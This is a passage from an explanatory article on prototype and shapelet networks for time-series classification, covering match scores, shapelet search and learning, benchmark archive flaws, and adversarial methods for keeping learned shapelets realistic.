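# Prototype and shapelet networks for time-series classification

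## Time series, shapelets and prototypes

Prototype and shapelet networks are machine-learning models that classify time series by comparing each new series with learned patterns. A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), the output of a motion sensor or a household's electricity use. Most neural networks return a class label and little that a person can check. Prototype and shapelet networks also return the pattern that matched and the part of the recording where it matched, so a cardiologist, for example, can judge whether the comparison makes medical sense. It remains unclear whether the label depended on that pattern, and a match that looks good is weak evidence that it did.

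### One heartbeat recording

*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small dataset of ECGs from people in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each recording lasts five seconds and has two signals, or channels, each sampled 128 times a second, so it consists of two rows of 640 numbers. A series with several channels is called multivariate, and one with a single channel is univariate. Each recording is labelled by when the episode stopped after the recording ended: within a second, on its own after at least a minute, or not for at least an hour.

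Time series classification is the task of predicting that label from the numbers. A classifier is a function that takes a series with $d$ channels and $T$ time steps and returns one of $C$ classes (here $d=2$, $T=640$, $C=3$). A training algorithm fits the function to the 15 labelled examples in this dataset, and researchers then count how many of 15 held-back recordings the function labels correctly.

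Most of the models compare subsequences, which are contiguous stretches of a series. A series of $T$ steps has $T-L+1$ subsequences of length $L$, so a one-second subsequence of this ECG, which is 128 steps long, can start at 513 places.

### Sliding a pattern along a series

To compare the pattern (1, 3) with the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0), we subtract the pattern from the first two values of the series, square the differences and average them. We then move the pattern one step to the right and repeat until it reaches the end of the series.

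| Start | Stretch of the series | Squared differences | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 9 | 4.5 |

The smallest value is 0, at the second position, where the series contains the pattern exactly. In general, for a pattern $S$ of length $L$ and a univariate series $X$,

$$d(S,X)=\min_i \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(s_j-x_{i+j-1})^2.$$

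This minimum is the simplest match score, a number that measures how well a series fits a pattern. Some software takes the square root of the summed squares without averaging. For a pattern of fixed length, this changes the score but not the position of the best match.

Taking the minimum deliberately discards the time at which the match happened. *Shapelet based time series machine learning*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library aeon, uses recordings of an actor's hand either drawing a gun or pointing a finger over 150 time steps. The pattern is a 25-step segment that begins at index 45 of a training series, and its best match in a test series begins at index 39. The match score carries no penalty for the movement coming slightly earlier. Plain squared distance does penalise a copy that is taller or slower, so many methods rescale each segment first (z-normalisation) or let it stretch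 in time (dynamic time warping).

A shapelet is a short pattern whose minimum distance to a time series is used as a feature for classifying that series. Lexiang Ye and Eamonn Keogh introduced the idea in 2009. They cut shapelets out of training series and used them in a decision tree, which sent a series down one branch if its distance to a shapelet fell below a threshold and down the other if not. *Shapelets*, a guide for the Python library tslearn, informally describes a good shapelet for two classes as one that is present in most series of one class and absent from series of the other. Later researchers gave a list of shapelet distances to an ordinary classifier, or used gradient descent to adjust the shapelets' values during training.

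### Prototypes and latent space

A prototype is a learned reference case with which a model compares its inputs. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) noted that the word's meaning varies. *ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) points out that even within time-series work, some researchers use it for a complete series and others for a piece of one. Here a prototype is either a whole series or a point in a network's internal space, and a prototypical part is a prototype that stands for a stretch of a training series. In the ProtoTSNet network, a prototypical part covers all channels between a start and an end time. On the ECGs above, a one-second part would be a block of 2 × 128 numbers.

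An encoder is the set of network layers that turns a series into vectors, and the internal space those vectors lie in is called the latent space. Many encoders consist of convolutional filters. A filter is a short row of weights, set by training, that slides along the series much as a shapelet does, but at each position it multiplies the weights by the series values and sums the products. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (Ismail Fawaz, 2024) illustrates this operation. The filter (−1, 1) turns the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) into (1, 2, −2, −1), which is positive where the series rises and negative where it falls. Further layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so a single latent value can depend on a long stretch of the input, called its receptive field.

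A filter can give a larger output on a poor match than on an exact copy of itself. For example, the filter (1, 3) gives 10 on (1, 3) and 30 on the stretch (3, 9), although the mean squared distance between (1, 3) and (3, 9) is 20.

A pattern in raw measurements has the same units as the data, so anyone can plot it on the same axes as the recording, but a latent point has no such axes. For example, an encoder that keeps only the rise from the first value of a stretch to the last turns both (1, 3) and (7, 9) into the number 2. Their latent distance is zero, although their raw mean squared distance is 36, and the number 2 does not determine which curve to draw. To show a latent point as a curve, designers must either train a second network, called a decoder, to draw one, or use a real stretch from the training data instead.

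Comparing inputs in a latent space is useful because raw distance is often a poor guide to the similarities that matter. The designers of the 2017 prototype network, which classified images, credited its performance to a latent space that adapts during training and so measures dissimilarity better than pixel-by-pixel distance. However, comparisons in latent space are harder to interpret. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who watches for equipment failure. The engineer reasons about overheating and thermal stress, but a network's hidden values generally correspond to neither.

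### Resemblance, location, reliance

Anyone who offers a matched pattern as the reason for a decision claims that the pattern looks like real data (resemblance), that it matched in the marked place (location), and that the decision depends on the match (reliance). Researchers also use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation shows what the output depends on, which amounts to a measure of reliance.

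Resemblance and location can hold even when reliance fails. Suppose a toy classifier for five-step series has one shapelet, (1, 3), copied from a training series. Its score is $4-2x_5-0.1d$, where $x_5$ is the last value of the series and $d$ is the minimum distance to the shapelet, and it answers "class A" when the score is positive. For the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0), the distance is 0 and the score is 4, so the answer is class A. The display places the shapelet over the second and third steps, which it matches exactly.

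Flattening the peak, so that the series becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), raises the distance to 2.5 and lowers the score to 3.75, but the predicted class is still A. If the original peak is kept and only the last value changes, to 4, the distance is the same as for the original series, but the score drops to −4 and the predicted class becomes B. The last value decides the class in this example, but the display doesn't mark it.

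Failures in practice can be less obvious. Almost every heartbeat contains one tall, sharp spike, so a shapelet that copies the spike will match nearly every recording in every class. The match will look convincing when the shapelet is overlaid on a recording, but it won't help distinguish the classes.

The location of a match can mislead too, because every series has a closest match, even if the pattern is absent. On the flattened series, the pattern (1, 3) still fits best over the values (0, 1), and a program will draw it there. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a related problem with shapelets shared across a whole dataset. When placed at their closest match in an individual series, they often align badly with what is distinctive in that series. *INSHAPE* instead selects segments from each series separately.

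Similarity is harder to interpret when prototypes are latent. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) states the underlying assumption that inputs close together in latent space should also look similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, challenged this assumption by showing that crafted noise or JPEG compression artefacts could distort comparisons in ProtoPNet, the image network on which ProtoTSNet builds. Even without such disturbances, a similarity score does not show whether colour or shape produced it, as *This looks like what?* (2025) notes. These experiments used images, so they identify a risk for time series but do not estimate how common it is.

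### Built in, or computed afterwards

The toy classifier is misleading even though it uses its shapelet in the computation. This matters because the usual argument for pattern-based models is that their explanations are built in. Researchers call such models ante hoc, or interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. For example, gradient methods estimate how sensitive the output is to each input value, and perturbation methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes.

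Post-hoc methods work on models of any design, but according to *CoLaX* (2026), gradient-based ones often give unstable or temporally incoherent explanations for time series. Because a post-hoc explanation is not part of the prediction, its faithfulness also needs an external check, and *AnchorMoE* (2026) calls such checks unreliable.

An explanation that uses shapelets can still be post hoc rather than built into the model. *ShapeX* (2025) learns shapelets to cut a series into segments, then perturbs the segments and scores their effect on a separate, opaque model using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Models with built-in shapelets usually contain a post-hoc step too. The classifier receives only the minimum distances, as Lee and colleagues observe, and a program draws the overlay on the recording later.

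A built-in pattern gives people arithmetic they can inspect. A reader of the toy score can see that the shapelet's weight is 0.1 and discount it accordingly. This benefit shrinks as the final classifier gets more complicated. The default classifier for aeon's shapelet transform is a rotation forest, which first combines the distances into new variables, making it difficult to trace importance back to a single shapelet.

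### The UCR and UEA archives

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from two public collections of datasets. One is the UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, which holds univariate problems. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) traces its growth from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128 in 2018. The archive contains ECGs, sensor traces and appliance power curves, but also many sequences that are not ordered by time, such as light spectra and leaf outlines.

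The UEA archive, from the University of East Anglia, holds 30 multivariate problems: nine in human activity recognition, six in brain recordings, five in audio, four in other kinds of motion, three in ECG and three in other areas. The problems have from 2 to 1,345 channels and series lengths from 8 to 17,984 steps. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded the archive to 133 problems under the name Multiverse in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, but older results are for the original 30.

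Papers often report average accuracy over an archive. This is a rough measure, partly because it gives every dataset equal weight regardless of size. The atrial fibrillation set has 15 test ECG recordings, while a set of insect wingbeat sounds has 20,000. Classifying one more ECG correctly raises a model's average over the 30 datasets by 0.22 percentage points, as much as classifying about 1,333 more wingbeats correctly.

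The tasks themselves are a bigger worry. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins. In 52 of them, the labels don't correspond to any real-world question, and in 41 the test set overlaps with the training set or otherwise depends on it. Only 38 are real tasks on data sampled over time. One simulated dataset, ShapeletSim, was designed so that shapelet methods would outperform others on it.

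The heartbeat datasets do poorly in this audit. The task in ECGFiveDays is to identify which of two dates a single person's ECG was recorded on, in TwoLeadECG which of two leads produced the trace, and in CinCECGTorso which of four people it came from. In ECG5000, an automatic procedure, not a clinician, labelled the five beat types. A network can score well on ECGFiveDays with a convincing-looking shapelet that reflects only how the electrodes were placed that day. Swelam and his co-authors still consider the archive reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they object to treating its averages as performance on real problems.

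Some of these tasks may not need patterns at all. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) shuffled the time steps of 112 UCR datasets, applying the same shuffle to every series in a dataset. This destroys every shape but keeps values from the same time step aligned across series. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs on 38 datasets for MiniRocket, a fast classifier that uses convolutional filters, and on 36 for Catch22, which computes summary features. Neither is a prototype network, so the results describe the datasets. But on about a third of them, a model could, like the toy classifier, display a shape while getting its accuracy from values at fixed steps.

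Authors also choose which datasets to average over. Dau and colleagues showed the danger of this with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series and compares what remains. It beat comparing the full series on all 20 datasets they picked for it, but on only 19 of the 85 datasets in the full archive at the time. Some selections are sensible and explained. *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) keeps 25 of the 30 UEA problems because it requires equal-length series of at least nine steps. Its average still isn't comparable with one over all 30.

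Dau and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by their ranks on each dataset instead of their raw accuracies. But a classifier's rank depends on which others are included in the comparison. In one of Ismail Fawaz's examples, replacing a third classifier reversed the order of two others and made the difference between them significant.

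## How shapelets are learned by gradient descent

The first shapelet classifiers extracted every possible subsequence from the training series, scored each one and kept the best. In principle, a shapelet could be any of infinitely many short curves. In *Time Series Shapelets*, Ye and Keogh required it to be a piece of a real series, partly "for simplicity" and partly because series of the same class presumably contain similar stretches, which make good candidates. Five years later, other researchers dropped this requirement and used gradient descent to learn the curve's shape.

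### Searching every subsequence

To score a candidate, the program computes its minimum distance to each training series and sorts the series by that distance. Ye and Keogh used information gain to measure how well this order separates the classes. It starts from the entropy of a group of series,

$$I=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the group. Entropy is zero when the group contains a single class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. A distance threshold divides the training set into two groups, and the information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size.

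Their example has ten series, six of class A and four of class B, with an entropy of 0.673. One threshold leaves five A series on the near side, and one A and four B series on the far side. The near group has zero entropy. The far group has an entropy of 0.500 and contains half the series, so the gain is 0.673 − 0.250 = 0.423. The program tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring distances, and the candidate with the highest gain becomes the first split in a decision tree. The search then repeats on the series in each branch.

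A decision tree that tests a single shapelet can be enough for a small problem. Ye and Keogh turned the outlines of leaves into series and searched for a shapelet that would separate stinging nettles from a lookalike plant, *Verbena urticifolia*. The search picked the part of the outline where the stem meets the leaf, which it does at almost a right angle in nettles and at a much shallower angle in *Verbena*. If any stretch of a leaf's outline is within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet, the tree returns *Verbena*, and otherwise it returns nettle. It is easy to establish that the tree relies on the shapelet, because the label changes exactly when the distance crosses 5.1.

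The drawback was the running time. The Trace dataset has 200 series of 275 steps, which contain 7,480,200 candidates between 3 and 275 steps long, and Ye and Keogh estimated that a plain search would take about three days. In general, $n$ series of length $T$ contain on the order of $nT^2$ candidates, and the program compares each candidate with about $nT$ stretches, which gives the $n^2T^3$ that Ye and Keogh reported. But each comparison can take up to $T$ subtractions, so the full running time is of order $n^2T^4$, and doubling the length of the series multiplies it by sixteen. Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020) give the same $n^2T^4$ figure in *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*.

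Ye and Keogh found two shortcuts that speed up the search without changing the result. The program stops adding up a distance once the running total exceeds the smallest distance found so far in that series. It also drops a candidate as soon as even the best possible arrangement of the remaining series could not beat the highest gain so far. On simulated lightning recordings of 2,000 steps, searching 160 series took about five days without the shortcuts, and using both made it roughly a thousand times faster. The speedup depends on the data because the second shortcut works best when a good candidate turns up early.

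### Distances as features

A shapelet tree repeats the slow search for shapelets at every branch, and decision trees are often less accurate than other classifiers. *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification* (Lines, Davis and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the search from the classifier. It searches the training data once, keeps the $k$ best shapelets, and represents each series by its minimum distances to them. Any classifier for tabular data can then be trained on these $k$ distances.

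With the shapelets (1, 3) and (1, 0), for example, the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) becomes the row (0, 0), because it contains both patterns exactly. The version with a flattened peak, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (2.5, 0). The first column distinguishes the two series and the second does not. (Lines and colleagues also z-normalised every stretch before comparing it, a step this example leaves out.)

The F-statistic replaced information gain as the measure of a candidate shapelet's quality. It compares the differences between the classes' average distances to the shapelet with the spread of distances inside each class. It needs no threshold and handles several classes more easily. Shifting a good shapelet by one step usually gives another good shapelet, so for each series, the program ranks all candidates and removes any that overlap a better one. It can still keep almost identical shapelets from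 two different series, because it scores every candidate separately.

A later version of the shapelet transform, used in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), a large comparison of classifiers, balances the number of shapelets across classes. It then passes the table of distances to eight classifiers, whose weighted vote decides the label, instead of the single threshold used in the leaf example.

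### Shapelets as free parameters

Josif Grabocka and colleagues abandoned the list of candidates in *Learning time-series shapelets* (2014). In their method, the values of a shapelet are parameters, like the weights of a neural network, and training changes them to reduce classification errors. Grabocka's lecture slides, *Time-series Classification*, set out the calculation for two classes, labelled $y=0$ and $y=1$.

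For a shapelet of length $L$, the program computes the same mean squared distance as before at every starting position $j$ in the series, written $D_j$. It then combines these distances into one match score. The earlier methods took the smallest, but Grabocka and colleagues used a smooth approximation, the soft minimum:

$$\hat M=\frac{\sum_j D_j\,e^{\alpha D_j}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha D_j}},\qquad \alpha\le 0.$$

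This is a weighted average of all the distances, with larger weights on smaller distances. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the average favors small distances. At $\alpha=0$, every window (a stretch of the series as long as the shapelet) counts equally, and as $\alpha$ becomes more negative, the average approaches the true minimum.

With $K$ shapelets, the model is an ordinary logistic regression on the shapelet distances $\hat M_k$. It computes $\hat y=w_0+\sum_k w_k\hat M_k$ and converts the result into a probability for class 1 with the logistic function $\sigma(\hat y)=1/(1+e^{-\hat y})$. If the weight $w_k$ is negative, a closer match to shapelet $k$ raises the probability of class 1. For more than two classes, the method fits one such regression per class.

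Training minimises the logistic loss, $-y\ln\sigma(\hat y)-(1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(\hat y))$, plus a penalty on large weights. The program takes the training series one at a time and makes small changes to $w_0$, to each $w_k$ and to every value of every shapelet, each in the direction that lowers the loss. For value $l$ of shapelet $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_{k,l}}=-(y-\sigma(\hat y))\;w_k\sum_j g_j\,\frac{2}{L}\,(s_{k,l}-x_{j+l-1}),$$

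$$g_j=\frac{e^{\alpha D_j}\,\bigl(1+\alpha(D_j-\hat M)\bigr)}{\sum_{j'}e^{\alpha D_{j'}}},$$

where $F$ is the loss for one series, and $D_j$ and $\hat M$ are the distances and soft minimum for shapelet $k$. The first factor is the prediction error, the second is the shapelet's weight, and $g_j$ measures how much window $j$ affects the match score. The last bracket is the gap between the shapelet and the data in that window.

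For example, suppose the shapelet is (1, 2), the series is (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) and $\alpha$ is so negative that only the closest window counts. That window is (1, 3), at a distance of 0.5. With $w_0=1$ and $w_1=-2$, $\hat y=0$ and the predicted probability is 0.5. If the series belongs to class 1, the error factor is −0.5, and multiplying it by $w_1$ gives 1. The gaps between the shapelet and the window are 0 and −1, so the gradient is (0, −1). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient changes the shapelet to (1, 2.1), which is closer to the window. If the series belongs to class 0, the gradient changes sign and the shapelet becomes (1, 1.9), which is further from the window.

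All the shapelets in the model share the same error factor, which gives joint training an advantage over ranking candidates one by one. If the other shapelets already classify a series confidently and correctly, the factor is close to zero and the series hardly changes the remaining shapelet. Series the model still misclassifies have much more influence, so a second shapelet is less likely to duplicate the first. The 2014 abstract describes this as capturing the interaction among shapelets.

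### Which windows shape the update

Comparing the pattern (1, 3) with the series (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) gave the distances 2.5, 0, 4 and 4.5. The true minimum is 0, while the soft minimum is about 0.30 at sharpness −1 and less than a billionth at −10. The table gives the influence $g_j$ of each window at both settings.

| Window | Distance $D_j$ | Influence at $\alpha=-1$ | Influence at $\alpha=-10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
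| 0, 1 | 2.5 | −0.089 | 0.000 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1.166 | 1.000 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| 1, 0 | 4.5 | −0.032 | 0.000 |

At $\alpha=-10$, only the exact match affects the update. At $\alpha=-1$, all four windows affect it, but the other three have a negative sign, so an update that lowers the soft minimum moves the shapelet towards the best window and away from the poor ones. The sign becomes negative when a window's distance exceeds $\hat M+1/|\alpha|$, about 1.30 here, so two windows that fit almost equally well would both attract the shapelet.

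At sharpness −1, an update that lowers the soft minimum raises the shapelet's second value above 3, even though (1, 3) already matches the best window exactly. The shapelet (1, 3.1) is farther from all four windows than (1, 3) is, but its soft minimum is lower, at 0.27 instead of 0.30. This happens because raising the value also increases the large distances, which reduces their weight in the average.

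The soft minimum also weakens the claim about location. A program that overlays the shapelet on the recording marks the second and third steps, where the distance is zero. A distance of zero adds nothing to the numerator of the soft minimum, so the entire score of 0.30 comes from the three windows that the program leaves unmarked. A sharp enough setting removes this problem because the score then reflects the distance at the marked stretch.

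Lipiński's *Time Series Classification with Shapelets* gives the usual reason for the soft minimum, which is that the minimum function is not differentiable. Kidger and colleagues consider the soft minimum unnecessary because the minimum is differentiable almost everywhere. The exceptions are ties, such as when two windows fit equally well. Away from a tie, the derivative is 1 for the best window and 0 for all the others, almost exactly as in the last column of the table. At a tie, software can pick either window.

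The toy numbers support them. A sharp soft minimum behaves like the plain one, while a blunt one trains the shapelet on a different quantity from the distance people later inspect. The soft minimum's advantage is that it shifts gradually between two nearly tied windows, where the plain minimum switches abruptly. The guide for tslearn, which includes an implementation of the 2014 method, defines the match with the plain minimum.

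### Starting points and lengths

Gradient descent adjusts shapelets in small steps, so the result depends on the starting curves. The 2014 method first uses k-means clustering to group segments of the training series by shape, then uses the average of each group as an initial shapelet. Because these shapelets are averages, they may not appear in any training series, even before gradient descent changes them.

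Training can then change a shapelet considerably. Grabocka's slides show two shapelets for the gun-or-pointing recordings at the start of training and after 400 and 800 passes through the training data. One starts almost flat, with values within roughly 0.3 of zero, and by pass 400 it ranges from about −2 to 1.

The updates do not change a shapelet's length, so designers choose a minimum length $L^{\min}$ and train groups of shapelets with lengths $L^{\min}$, $2L^{\min}$ and so on, up to a chosen multiple. By default, pyts, another Python library, sets the number of shapelets of each length to 20% of the number of time steps and the minimum length to 10%. For the 150-step gun recordings, that means 30 shapelets of each length, the shortest 15 steps long. A model with this many shapelets is far harder to read than a leaf tree with one.

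Kidger and colleagues estimate that gradient training takes computation of order $nT^2$, against $n^2T^4$ for exhaustive search. That is a big improvement for long series, but the estimate leaves out the number of shapelets and the number of passes through the data. Wistuba, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme, who had all worked on the 2014 method, warned in *Ultra-Fast Shapelets for Time Series Classification* (2015) that it could in practice run more slowly than exhaustive search, and that its accuracy depended heavily on the initial shapelets.

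Training can also fail outright. *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* describes a version that checks halfway through training whether the loss has become infinite or the model is misclassifying every training series. If either has happened, the program cuts the step size to a third and starts again. On some datasets the restarts never ended, so the researchers allowed at most five. The tslearn guide warns of exploding or vanishing gradients and advises users to normalise their data first.

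### Accuracy in 2014 and since

*Learning time-series shapelets* reported statistically significant improvements in wins and ranks over 13 other methods on 28 datasets.

The 2016 comparison was less favourable. Its researchers could reproduce the output of the released code but not the published accuracies. The method's author attributed the difference to a missing component, Adagrad, which adjusts the step size for each parameter during training. Even using the published accuracies, the researchers found no significant difference between learned shapelets and the shapelet transform. Learning shapelets instead of selecting them from the training series reduced the computation needed in theory, but it did not clearly improve classification over well-chosen real segments.

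Real segments may not even need to be chosen carefully. Wistuba and colleagues picked them at random and relied on the classifier to select the useful ones. They found accuracy comparable to that of other shapelet methods, at a small fraction of the running time. They argued that this works because useful patterns recur. Each of the 50 training series in the gun dataset probably contains a good shapelet, and slightly longer or shorter versions of it do nearly as well. They estimated that this gives about 1,230 good candidates, so a random sample of 1% of all subsequences is very likely to include some.

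Random selection has held up well. *Bake off redux* (2023) lists the balance between optimisation, randomisation and interpretability as one of four main themes in shapelet research after the first large comparison. In his 2025 thesis, Ismail Fawaz still ranked a random method, RDST, as the best shapelet method on the UCR archive. RDST samples many shapelets from the training series and dilates some of them, which means their values are compared with time steps separated by regular gaps. Random selection alone can't explain RDST's lead, because its features contain more than the minimum distance. According to the aeon tutorial, they also record where each shapelet fits best and how often it fits closely.

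In the 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues, learned shapelets came last of seven methods on the 128 UCR datasets, with an average accuracy of 62.6%, but third of six on the 30 UEA datasets, with 71.5%. The UCR figure is so low that the training may have worked poorly, since the method has a history of failed runs and is sensitive to its starting point. Lee and colleagues also tested their own method, INSHAPE, which came first on both archives, and they left out RDST. Still, no recent result here suggests that the 2014 method is competitive in its original form.

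### What a learned shapelet no longer guarantees

A shapelet found by search comes from a known time in a known recording, so Ye and Keogh could use the original video to explain the one they found in the gun data. It was a dip near the end of the movement in the recordings without a gun. The video showed that without a gun, the actor let her hand drop to her side, and it swung slightly too far. With a gun, she lowered it more carefully, feeling for the holster, and there was no dip.

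A searched shapelet is an exact copy of a stretch of at least one real series, whereas a learned one may not closely resemble any. A user can look up a learned shapelet's closest match in a recording, but the fit may be poor. The 2014 loss does not reward a shapelet for looking like the data, and Kidger and colleagues note that the distance between a shapelet and a series can be useful for prediction even when the two don't look alike. The aeon tutorial presents this freedom as the purpose of such methods, since the best shapelets for a dataset may not be present in the training data. However, it also makes learned shapelets less useful as explanations.

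## Keeping learned shapelets close to real data

Since 2019, several groups have kept gradient training but added a way to make the shapelets resemble real data. Without this addition, a shapelet can separate the classes perfectly without resembling anything in the data.

### A shapelet that no series contains

Suppose one class contains series like (0, 1, 0) and the other contains series like (0, 2, 0). The model has one shapelet, a single value long. If that value is 5, the closest point in either series is the peak, at a squared distance of 16 in the first and 9 in the second. A threshold of 12.5 separates the classes perfectly, although no series contains a 5.

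An exact copy of the taller bump would also separate the classes, with distances of 1 and 0, but the gap between them would be only 1, compared with 7 for the shapelet of height 5. For any height $s$ of at least 2, the gap is $(s-1)^2-(s-2)^2=2s-3$, which grows as the shapelet moves away from the data. A larger gap lets the logistic regression reach the same confidence with a smaller weight. Because the 2014 loss penalises large weights, drift can lower the loss in this example.

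The gradient updates have the same effect. If the shapelet starts as an exact copy of the taller bump, the series with that bump doesn't pull on it, because it already fits. The series with the lower bump still pushes it upwards. Above height 2, the taller bump pulls the shapelet back in proportion to $s-2$, but the lower bump pushes it up in proportion to $s-1$, so the push is stronger while the model's predictions for both series are equally uncertain.

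Location and reliance both hold here. The shapelet matches at the bump, and the label depends on the match. Only resemblance fails.

Kidger and colleagues trained ordinary learned shapelets on PenDigits, a dataset of handwritten digits recorded as eight pen positions each, and picked out the most informative shapelet for each digit. The same shapelet was chosen for both 0 and 1. For 1, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the training example closest to the chosen shapelet was a different digit, and most of the shapelets looked like random noise. The model still classified 97.5% of the test digits correctly.

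Their own model penalised the distance between each shapelet and the nearest training series. It scored 97.3%, and every digit now had its own shapelet, close to an example of the right digit. The shapelets for 5 and 6 both traced the bottom loop, but in opposite directions, because people tend to draw them that way. The improvement may not be due to the penalty alone, since this model also learned the length of each shapelet and a weight for each channel.

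Learned shapelets can drift away from real data during training even when they start as averages of real segments. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Dynamic Shapelet Networks*, trained the 2014 method on an electricity-demand dataset with this starting point, which its designers recommend. After training, even the shapelet that best fitted a given series did not resemble any part of it.

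### Training against a discriminator

Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, used a second neural network to detect unrealistic shapelets. Their classifier is a small convolutional network that keeps the largest output of each filter and computes class probabilities from those outputs. They call the filters shapelets and use 60 per class, with lengths of 20%, 40% and 60% of the series.

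The second network, the discriminator, takes a short curve and returns a score $D$. It learns to give high scores to real subsequences and low scores to shapelets. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another learns to recognise it. Here the fakes are the classifier's own filters, so there is no separate network to generate them.

Each round of training consists of three updates. The first is ordinary classifier training, which changes the filters and the class weights to reduce classification errors. The second changes only the discriminator, to reduce

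$$L_d=\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde x$ is a randomly chosen shapelet, $x$ is a random stretch of a training series and $\hat x$ is a random blend of the two. The first two terms reward the discriminator for scoring real stretches above shapelets. The last term keeps the slope of the score close to 1 between them, so the score rises steadily on the way from a shapelet to real data.

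The third update uses that slope to change only the shapelets. It reduces $L_r=-\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)]$, which makes the shapelets more realistic as scored by the discriminator. This step doesn't use the class labels. In each of 8,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues ran 15 batches of the first update, 20 of the second and 17 of the third. On the Wine dataset, a shapelet that looked nothing like the data after 20 rounds had become realistic by the end.

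They tested the method on 85 UCR datasets. The table also gives their results for Herring, a two-class problem on outlines of fish ear bones, which they used to illustrate the explanations.

| Model | Average, 85 datasets | Herring |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets (2014 method) | 77% | 62.5% |
| Convolutional network, no discriminator | 80% | 62.5% |
| Convolutional network with discriminator | 76% | 56.25% |

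The discriminator therefore lowered the network's accuracy by about four points on average. On Adiac, which has 37 classes, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 39.9%. The 2014 method leads by one point on average, but it would lead by roughly three without the three datasets on which it did extremely badly, including OliveOil, where its accuracy was 16.7%.

Wang and colleagues drew the three most influential shapelets from each method over a test outline from the Herring dataset. Those from the 2014 method fitted badly, while those from the adversarial network followed the central hump. But the adversarial network was less accurate, even though its shapelets gave the better-looking explanation. Its accuracy corresponds to 36 of the 64 test outlines classified correctly, which is not much better than guessing, compared with 40 for the 2014 method.

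A later version of the work, *Adversarial Regularization for Explainable-by-Design Time Series Classification* by Wang, Emonet and colleagues, also measured how closely the shapelets resemble real data, using the average distance from each shapelet to the closest stretch in the dataset. The adversarial shapelets were closer to real data than the 2014 ones on 48 of the 85 datasets, tied on 4 and further away on 33. This is an improvement overall, but a smaller one than the selected plots suggest.

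### Shapelets generated for each series

Ma and colleagues also objected that learned shapelets stay fixed after training. A heartbeat in a new recording may be a little wider or flatter than any shapelet allows for. Their Adversarial Dynamic Shapelet Network (ADSN) therefore generates new shapelets for each series it classifies.

The generator lists all stretches of length $L$ in the input series. Each value of a new shapelet is a constant plus a weighted sum of the values at the same position and its two neighbours in every stretch. A series of 150 steps has 121 stretches of length 30, so a shapelet of that length needs 363 weights, three per stretch. The weights are fixed after training, but the shapelets change with the input. A linear classifier then uses the shapelet distances, as in the 2014 method.

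A discriminator again pushes the shapelets towards real subsequences, and another penalty keeps them different from one another. Both are extra terms in a single loss, with small weights (0.05 and 0.01).

ADSN compares each shapelet with the same series it was generated from, so a generator that copied a stretch exactly would give a distance of zero for every series in every class, which would be useless for classification. Ma and colleagues point this out and say they want shapelets that are similar to real stretches but not identical. All the information about the class is therefore in the mismatch. If a generator draws every bump 10% too tall, the bumps of height 1 and 2 in the earlier example give distances of 0.1 and 0.2, which is enough to separate the classes. Someone looking at the overlay would see a nearly perfect fit in both cases and could not tell why the labels differ.

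ADSN had the best result on 15 of 26 datasets in a comparison with six earlier shapelet methods, and it scored 70.3% on Herring. Adding the discriminator improved accuracy on 18 of the 26 datasets, made no difference on 4 and reduced it on 4. This contrasts with Wang's results, possibly because Ma and colleagues tuned their network for each dataset, while Wang and colleagues used the same settings throughout.

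Ma and colleagues plotted three ECGs of the same class from ECGFiveDays, along with the shapelet closest to the T wave, the hump that follows the main spike of a heartbeat. The 2014 method used the same shapelet for all three, and it fitted poorly. ADSN generated a different shapelet for each. This is a good demonstration of ADSN's flexibility, but the classes in this dataset are only recording dates.

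Wang and colleagues object that ADSN's shapelets are outputs of a convolution, while the filters detect the patterns. They point out that shapelets generated for one series cannot describe a whole class. They accept that ADSN is the more accurate of the two methods.

### When a filter is a shapelet

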